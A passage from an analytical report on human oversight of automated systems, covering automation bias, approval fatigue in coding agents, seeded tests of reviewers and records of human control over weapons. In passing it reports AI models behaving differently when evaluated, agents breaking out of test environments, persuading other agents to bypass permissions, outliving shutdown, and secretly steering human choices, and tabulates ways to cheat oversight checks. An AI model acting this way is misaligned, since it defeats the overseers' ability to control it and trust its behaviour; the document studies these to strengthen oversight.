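In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people reversed it in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their identification 67.9% of the time when a humanlike robot that talked and gestured disagreed with them, and 65.1% of the time when the machine only displayed text.

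But participants couldn't look at the symbol again, so they had only a brief memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. They began about 55% confident on average, and those who gave in had been less confident than those who didn't. Nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they couldn't find out that the robot was guessing. Deferring is understandable under those conditions. The result is best read as a measure of how much people defer when they lack good evidence of their own. An operator who sees only the words "target matched" would be in much the same position.

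### Patriot and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn write that the causes included failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped the error spread.

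It is hard to say how much of this was automation bias in the psychologists' sense. A crew that sees a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile has received wrong advice, but following it is bias only if the crew had better evidence and enough time to use it. If commanders taught the crew to rely on the automated settings, the procedure is also at fault. Kahn and colleagues make this point about software that recommends targets. Personnel who obey an order to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants aren't showing a personal bias, and whoever wrote the order is responsible.

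The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli military system, raises the same problem. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used Lavender to mark Palestinian men in Gaza as suspected militants. According to their sources, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

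Kahn and colleagues also call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later *Washington Post* article, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

If the first reports were right, the officers' check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man it had confused with a militant. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision was how much uncertainty to accept, and commanders made it before any officer looked at a name. More time would then have changed little unless the officers could also apply a stricter standard.

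### Permission requests in coding agents

Companies that make coding agents report a similar problem with their own users. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post by Gomes and McPeak for the coding tool Cursor, makes the same observation. Both companies offer an automated alternative to approval requests, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, but they can also see how people use their products.

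According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate could be partly justified. The contrast with plans is more informative. Most users will have an opinion about a plan, because it is written in ordinary language and describes something they want, whereas a permission request is often a line of code that appears in the middle of other work. Some of the difference may come from taste, though, since people can dislike a harmless plan but few care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

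About 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they have had 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more. They stop Claude in about 9% of turns (single stretches of uninterrupted work), while users with around ten sessions stop it in 5%.

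Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each step and instead watch and step in when needed. This is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The interpretation fits the figures, but an interruption doesn't show that the user caught a mistake that mattered. Experienced users may also have more to interrupt because they give Claude harder tasks. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones.

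### An experiment with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. For comparison, Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each tool call in place of the user.

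The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can work out the remaining counts by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they caught about 5%. The drop looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

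The experiment can't distinguish automation bias from fatigue or inattention, because no comparison group judged the same commands without an agent proposing them. The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so mistakes had no consequences for them. A shop owner might be more careful with real customer records. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and a double charge hidden in a long release would be much harder to notice.

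Anthropic used the result to support a change to its own product, making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It also cited real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

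### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A break may restore attention lost during a session, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that over longer periods "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who supervises an agent writes less code and solves fewer problems alone, and so gradually loses the skills needed to notice when the agent is wrong. Researchers call this deskilling. The argument goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, but still have to take over when it fails.

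There is direct evidence that people supervise agents badly, but it doesn't establish that people have become worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. These developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became distant from the code they had to review. Other developers have written that they find it hard to stay engaged.

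Most of the evidence for lost skill comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity, but writing an essay with a chatbot differs from checking an agent's work. Researchers could test for lost skill directly by measuring how well people find errors before and after several months of supervising agents, and comparing them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

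Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users tend to approve requests that read smoothly, so training an agent to produce whatever users approve could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make users even less likely to read closely.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out. The growing number of interruptions by experienced Claude Code users might be an early sign of it.

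### People who reject good advice

Some groups defer much less. Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

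The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, answering 77% correctly in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge and skill. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when people were more used to AI.

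Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion, meaning premature distrust of an automated adviser. That figure is probably too high, because the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject correct advice about nine times out of ten. The count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and didn't need changing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own answers.

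Rejecting correct advice from an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

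People may also trust machines less on moral questions than on technical ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it, so their written reasons are weaker evidence than their behavior.

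Experience reduces automation bias in some settings but not in others. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a computer system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. A sense of responsibility may matter more. In simulated flights with automation failures, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance didn't change significantly. A company can't assume that naming someone as the responsible approver will make that person check more carefully.

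### Changes to the screen and the task

Reminding people to check seems to do little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flights, either alone or in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction from the computer aid. Some students learned in training that they *must* verify instructions, and others that they could. Neither the prompt nor the training significantly reduced errors. Adding a second crew member didn't either, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. Companies that respond to a bad approval by adding another approver who is busy with other work may therefore see little improvement.

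Students whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. A likely reason is that an instruction gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event.

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they see the machine's answer, or let them choose whether to see it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which these designs reduced overtrust in AI. The shop owner could apply the same idea by writing down what a release should change before seeing it, but nobody would do that before each of 300 tool calls. Mitchell and colleagues also report early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

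Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge them in context. Automatic checks can handle whatever doesn't require judgment. More explanation isn't always better, because users rarely read explanations closely and a wrong one can increase their trust. For the longer term, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. An employer could also track how long reviews take or plant known errors in the requests, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that the employer could use the data to judge employees' performance.

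### When an approval still adds something

Human approval is useful if the person can catch mistakes that the rest of the system would miss. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers rejected six of these, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode had already blocked. Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped few more dangerous commands, probably because the testers knew little about the project that auto mode's classifier didn't.

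A real shop owner often knows more, for example that a sale starts on Friday or that a database table labelled "old" still contains live orders. In Anthropic's usage data, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Such knowledge is most useful when the agent proposes a plan, deletes data or releases a new version. An owner who gets five of these approval requests a day instead of 300 an hour has time to make a test purchase before answering. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which makes sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system.

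The owner also has to be able to refuse without much trouble. If the only choices are to approve a deletion or abandon the task, a busy owner will be tempted to approve it. A third button that lists the records the agent is about to delete would let the owner check them without first having to justify a refusal.

For the munition, the operator's confirmation is most useful when the operator can see something the seeker can't detect, such as live video of the road beside the radar. Video helps only if the operator has time to watch it. With two seconds to answer, the operator might notice a vehicle beside the radar without recognizing it as an ambulance.

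## Which criteria can be checked

Suppose an insurer asks whether a person really controls releases by the online shop's coding agent, and the owner says yes. To check this, the insurer needs a test, the access to run it, and an idea of which result would prove the owner wrong. A criterion is checkable here if someone other than the person under scrutiny could obtain such a result. For example, "The agent can't release a version without the owner's approval" is checkable because one unapproved release would refute it. Nobody can check "The owner takes approvals seriously" in this way, at least until somebody says what would count against it.

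Which criteria can be checked depends largely on what the checker can access. If a shop uses an AI agent, a customer can read only what the shop publishes, while an auditor may get the shop's logs and a tester may get a working copy of the agent. An army's lawyers can examine a munition's software before the army buys it, but a foreign government normally can't.

| Criterion | Test | Evidence needed | Way to cheat |
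|---|---|---|---|
| No action without a person | Withhold all human input | A working copy with the live settings | Let a script click "approve" |
| Silence means no | Let requests expire | Logs of requests and of actions | Resend the request until someone clicks |
| A stop command works in time | Press stop at random moments | Times recorded by the systems the agent affects | Time the acknowledgement, not the last effect |
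| Limits hold | Attempt forbidden actions | Permission settings and results of the attempts | Split one action into several small ones |
| The weapon can't select its own targets | Inspect and try out the software | The weapon, its code and later updates | Install other software after the inspection |
| The agent can't do a certain task | Set the task with all its tools | A full list of tools and permissions | Add a tool after the test |
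| The reviewer notices harmful requests | Mix known-bad requests into real ones | Approval rates for harmful and harmless requests | Warn the reviewer, or use easy cases |
| The reviewer understands and means well | No direct test | Explanations, working conditions, test results | Rehearse the answers |

### Tests with access to the system

A tester can test whether the owner is in the loop for releases by letting the agent prepare one in a copy of the shop, leaving its requests unanswered and watching whether a new version appears. If one does, the owner isn't in the loop. If none does, the result is less conclusive, because the definition by Baum and Laux covers every way the process could run and the tester has seen only a few. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences before it runs, since developers build agents to work without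 step-by-step instructions.

The tester can avoid much of this problem by examining the gate instead of the agent. If only one program has the password for releases, and that program works only with an approval, it doesn't matter how the agent reaches it. The tester then has to look for ways around the gate, such as a copy of the password in a settings file that the agent can read.

The approval also has to come from a person. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise against letting agents act under their users' credentials. If the shop's agent logs in as the owner, the log looks the same whether the owner or the agent clicked "approve".

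To test a stop command, the tester measures the time from pressing the button to the agent's last effect on anything else. Reid and colleagues warn that other agents it launched can keep running after somebody shuts it down. The tester also needs to check the state the stop leaves behind, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act refers to a halt "in a safe state". A stop that takes one second but leaves half of a shop's orders in the old database and half in the new one would fail.

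When an engineer tests the button with a finger already on it, the test leaves out the time people need to notice a problem. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring three delays: from the agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to human review, and from review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. The shop's agent would make 750 tool calls in 2.5 hours.

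A tester should try to get past a limit indirectly as well as directly, for example by requesting a hundred payments below a payment cap and one above it. Reid and colleagues describe two other weaknesses that a tester could look for. An agent without permission to delete records may persuade an agent with that permission to delete them, and a system that checks permissions only at the start of a job may let an agent finish the job after someone revokes its permissions. A pass is more conclusive when software enforces the limit than when the limit is only an instruction to the model.

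*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them. For human oversight, it would have an assessor check whether an operator can take control of the system at any time, and whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. The second is much harder to check because it includes whether operators would notice a problem.

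### Capabilities that change after the test

A weapon could be made more autonomous after it passes an inspection. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scientists who favour a ban, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider weapons that can already find, track and rank targets but wait for a person's "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software. They think it is virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and they expect governments to reject any attempt to do so as far too intrusive.

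Inspectors can't reliably tell from a weapon's appearance whether it can operate by itself. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link is presumably meant to operate by itself, but that a vehicle with either one may also be able to. An inspector with full access could compare the installed software, bit by bit, with the version that reviewers had tested. This would detect changes made before the inspection, but the crew could still load another version the next day.

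The Geneva definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it would be difficult to enforce against a government determined to cheat. Large-scale cheating would be harder to hide. Gubrud and Altmann expect militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing under autonomous control, which other governments might notice. Better simulation may have weakened this argument since 2013, because developers can do more of the testing indoors.

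An agent's capability depends on its tools as well as its model. The shop's agent can't release anything without a way to deploy, so someone who tests it before it has one learns little about what it can do afterward. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a tester will try only a few of them. Some agents can also connect to new services while they run.

According to Reid and colleagues, risk assessors in companies have to sign off on a system whose possible activities nobody can list, so many agents never get beyond the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until a conventional assessment can cover them. Assessors can then check the agent's limits instead of its capabilities, which is easier, but the restrictions make the agent less useful.

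Failure at a task is also weaker evidence of what an agent can do than success. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has shown that it can, but one that stays inside may still be able to break out.

### Understanding, judgement and intention

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, some much easier for an outsider to check than others. A tester can check causal power by pressing "reject" and seeing whether the release stops. The tester can check epistemic access in part by recording what was on the owner's screen, but this doesn't show what the owner understood. Working hours and the number of requests provide some evidence of self-control. There is almost no evidence of intentions to examine, but an auditor can at least find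 out whether the owner loses money by rejecting a release.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) similarly argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it is hard to define when overseers understand a system's limits well enough to satisfy Article 14, or are sufficiently aware of their own automation bias. A training certificate is weak evidence of either, because it mostly shows that someone attended the training.

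An organisation can test understanding indirectly. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The organisation can then score the reviewers on accuracy and speed. If a shop owner can't explain how last week's release changed refunds, they probably didn't understand it when they approved it. But a correct explanation doesn't show that they understood it then, because they may have worked it out during the test.

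Gubrud and Altmann questioned what an operator must do to "select" a target under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They asked whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target or can just say "go" when only one group is in view, and whether a conscious decision could be enough with a brain-computer interface. Their proposed standard may require an unmistakable physical action whenever there is any ambiguity about the target, and another to start the attack. An inspector can verify these actions, but not how much thought preceded them.

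### Two reviewers who approve 93% of requests

We can check whether a reviewer's answers depend on the requests, even though we can't observe the reviewer's judgement. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and Ana and Ben each review them all. Ana reads them and rejects 6 harmful requests and 64 harmless ones. Ben rejects 7% at random. The table shows Ana's results and Ben's expected results.

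| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests approved | 93% | 93% |
| Harmful requests rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 990 | 64 | 69.3 |
| Approval rate for harmless requests | 93.5% | 93% |
| Approval rate for harmful requests | 40% | 93% |
| Ratio of these two approval rates | 2.3 | 1 |

The overall approval rate doesn't show the difference between Ana and Ben because it combines outcomes that a fair test has to separate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four such outcomes for airport screeners, who can be right or wrong about either a dangerous bag or a harmless one.

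The ratio in the last row uses all four outcomes, dividing the approval rate for harmless requests by the approval rate for harmful ones. A ratio of 1 means that an approval gives no information about whether the request is harmful. About 9 of the 930 requests that Ben approves are harmful (1%), the same share as among all the requests he reviews. Of the 930 requests that Ana approves, only 4 are harmful (0.4%).

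An auditor should still ask for both approval rates. A reviewer who approved 23% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones would also have a ratio of 2.3, while blocking most of the agent's work. Ten harmful requests are a small sample. Ben would catch at least one of them about half the time, but six or more only about once in 50,000 attempts.

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, users had a general approval rate of 97%, and hired testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 1.1, which is closer to Ben's ratio than to Ana's. This is only a rough indication because the two rates come from different groups of people.

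Cheng and Cheng treat repeated approval as a possible sign that a company can automate an action. Ana's and Ben's approval records would look equally good to a company that used this criterion.

Calculating the ratio requires knowing which requests were harmful, and people disagree about that. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of software that decides which agent actions to send to a person, had reviewers label 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If Ana rejects a request that another careful reviewer would approve, it isn't obvious which of them is wrong.

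### The time available for each request

If one person has to approve 300 tool calls in an hour, they have at most 12 seconds for each on average. An auditor can calculate this from a log without judging any of the requests. The result can show that careful review was impossible. For example, an owner who approved 300 releases in an hour can't have made a test purchase for each one, because a test purchase takes longer than 12 seconds. But having plenty of time doesn't show that the review was careful, since a reviewer could spend three minutes on each request and still answer at random.

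Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum workload for each reviewer based on the risk of the requests. Organisations would track approvals per hour, time spent on each request, how long requests have been waiting and how often reviewers override the agent. If the load exceeded the maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

Airports already have a rule of this kind. The EU lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which adds that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a 20-minute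 limit, whether or not 20 minutes is the right length.

Asking a person to approve fewer actions can make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* finds that safety is greatest when the software sends some actions, but not all, to a person for approval, because each extra request uses up attention. An auditor who measured oversight by counting approval requests would therefore reward some less safe designs.

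Workload limits also need to allow for emergencies. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, selected from roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reviewing 5,000 flags from a single incident could take years at that pace, though they acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test mixes known-bad requests into the real ones and counts how many the reviewer catches. At the shop, a colleague might insert a release that charges customers twice, with a safeguard that keeps it from running even if the owner approves it. The colleague made the request harmful on purpose, so the right answer is much less open to dispute.

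The idea is older than AI agents and airport X-ray screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new scanners at American airports would randomly show security staff fictional images of guns and other dangerous items and record their responses.

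This system, threat image projection, is now common around the world. The scanner adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the scanner added the weapon. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum need more training, and at many airports they have to pass a test before returning to the job.

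Other fields also use seeded tests. American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside samples from real patients or face sanctions. The examiners know the correct results for the test samples, but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues cite this precedent in proposing seeded tests for AI companies.

The number of cases a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. If a reviewer catches all 59 seeded cases, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. A reviewer with a 5% miss rate would catch all 59 with probability 0.95^59, or about 0.048, and a reviewer with a higher miss rate would be less likely to do so. With 58 cases the probability is slightly above 0.05, so 58 are too few. If the reviewer misses one case, the test needs 93 cases to support the same claim. To show that the miss rate is below 1% with the same confidence, the test needs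 299 cases without a miss.

Without seeding, a tester would need 5,900 real requests to get 59 harmful ones if 1% are harmful, and the harmful ones wouldn't be labeled. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and about as hard to catch as real ones. The tester also has to check the approval rate for harmless requests, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

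Comparing reviewers with one another takes more cases. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They needed about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. That number was enough only when the average detection rate was below 90%. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

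It also matters where the tester inserts the bad requests. Suppose a filter checks all 300 of the agent's calls and sends 20 to the owner. If it sends the owner only half of the harmful calls, the other half get through even if the owner catches every one they are shown. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose placing flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting those that get past both the automated monitors and the people.

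### Objections to seeded tests

Reviewers may recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 projected images. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they found that 34% looked wrong. Some images showed a weapon passing through another object, and others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag, so better design could remove much of it.

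A fake tool call can look out of place, and the owner might notice, for example, a request to delete customer records while the agent is fixing a typing error. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses from the organisation's own past, which should fit the work better. Reviewers first judge each past case with plenty of time and resources to find the right answer. The organisation then compares these answers with what they catch under their normal workload.

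Real harms may be harder to catch than even realistic test cases. Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who detected more projected images also did better in covert tests, but that they caught a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average. A score on seeded cases is therefore more useful for comparing reviewers, or following one reviewer over time, than for predicting how many real attacks that reviewer will stop.

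Seeding bad requests also changes the reviewer's job. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and projected weapons make threats more frequent and give screeners feedback. A reviewer who does well when 3% of requests are bad may do worse when the test ends and the rate drops to one in 1,000. One answer is to keep the test running permanently, so that it both measures performance and keeps the reviewer alert.

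Test results can make airport screeners look better than they are. Detection rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, perhaps because screeners improved or perhaps because they had come to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported their results for projected images, although the Transportation Security Administration required them to. The agency's own covert tests also gave unreliable pass rates, which an independent contractor's tests indicated were probably too high.

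Two offices in the agency ran covert tests, and a later GAO review found that only the inspection office had a process that produced good results. The review recommended that the agency examine what affected the secrecy and consistency of tests run by local airport officials, HSToday reported. For people reviewing an AI agent's work, this is a reason to have someone other than their manager choose the test cases, change them often and publish the number of tests along with the score.

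These replies don't remove the bias, but Pistillo and colleagues note that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor score is therefore strong evidence of poor oversight, but a good score is less conclusive.

Seeded tests are harder to use with weapons. A false target on a live confirmation screen could distract the operator from a real one, and an operator who expects tests might mistake a real strike for an exercise. An army could run the tests in a simulator with the same screen and time limits, but it couldn't easily reproduce the fear and fatigue of battle.

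### Compliance with oversight rules

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing whether an organisation complies with rules such as Article 14. In one, an auditor uses a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but a shop whose owner approves everything could still pass.

The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over from hiring to medicine, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment after a software update or a change of staff. Some harms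 also have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then running an experiment if the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. Small businesses would suffer most from the uncertainty because they can't afford a compliance department.

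Regulators have begun to move beyond checklists. *Human review*, audit guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to log when reviewers challenge or override an automated decision and what they considered. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, to make sure their input is meaningful. This is close to a seeded test, but the guidance lists it only as an option.

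The ICO's recent work on recruitment relied on conversations with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The ICO's assessment published with draft guidance in May also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

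For AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommend seeded tests, with the share of seeded errors caught as one of the figures to track. They report that AIUC-1, a standard for agents, already requires a record of each agent's actions. An auditor can use such records to calculate time budgets and approval rates, but not to identify which approvals were mistakes.

AI companies have tested their automated monitors more thoroughly than the employees who review what the monitors flag. Apollo Research, the organisation behind the proposal by Pistillo and colleagues, has inserted failures into records of real agent activity to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the employees. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, hired testers acted as ordinary users rather than as employees reviewing flags. OpenAI lists reliability standards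 for its human reviewers as future work.

Pistillo and colleagues would extend the method to a company's biggest decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a new model. AI agents would occasionally submit a deliberately flawed proposal, and the company would report how often the people responsible overrode it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring. But such decisions are rare, so collecting 59 cases could take years.

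### Records of human control over weapons

Governments can't easily confirm that a weapon has no autonomous mode, but they might be able to confirm that a person controlled a particular attack. Gubrud offers this as the answer to people who say that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. The scheme that he and Altmann proposed in 2013 would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator's console records the moments before an attack, including what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and commander.
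2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box" on the console, whose design is public, stores the time of the command and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the record. If anyone later changes the record, the hash no longer matches.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes and check that the boxes work. The codes reveal nothing about the attack itself.
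5. If there is enough evidence that a weapon attacked by itself, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

Failures would include a shot with no matching command, a command issued after the weapon fired, or a record that doesn't match its hash. A munition whose operator confirms each attack could pass, but the munition without a link could not, because its operator never selects a particular radar. Gubrud and Altmann intend this result because they want a person to select every target, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. Under a rule that accepted limits set beforehand, the record would have to contain those limits instead.

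The record would also give some evidence of the quality of the decision. Investigators could see if the operator was shown only the words "target matched" or answered after half a second, but they couldn't tell whether an operator who looked at a good video for ten seconds was thinking about it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A hash also protects a record only against later changes, so it wouldn't expose footage staged at the time.

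The scheme depends on states registering all their remotely operated weapons, because an undeclared one would have no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann call it a conceptual sketch and would combine it with inspections and ordinary intelligence gathering. They also point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no verification, including those on blinding lasers and expanding bullets. No treaty negotiations are under way in Geneva, so no organisation exists to collect the codes, though an army could keep such records for its own investigations.

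The shop could do something similar with little effort. Its release program could save each request as the owner saw it, with the answer and the time, and send a hash of the record to the insurer. After a bad release, the owner could not rewrite the log undetected, and the insurer could check what the owner had seen and how long they took to answer.
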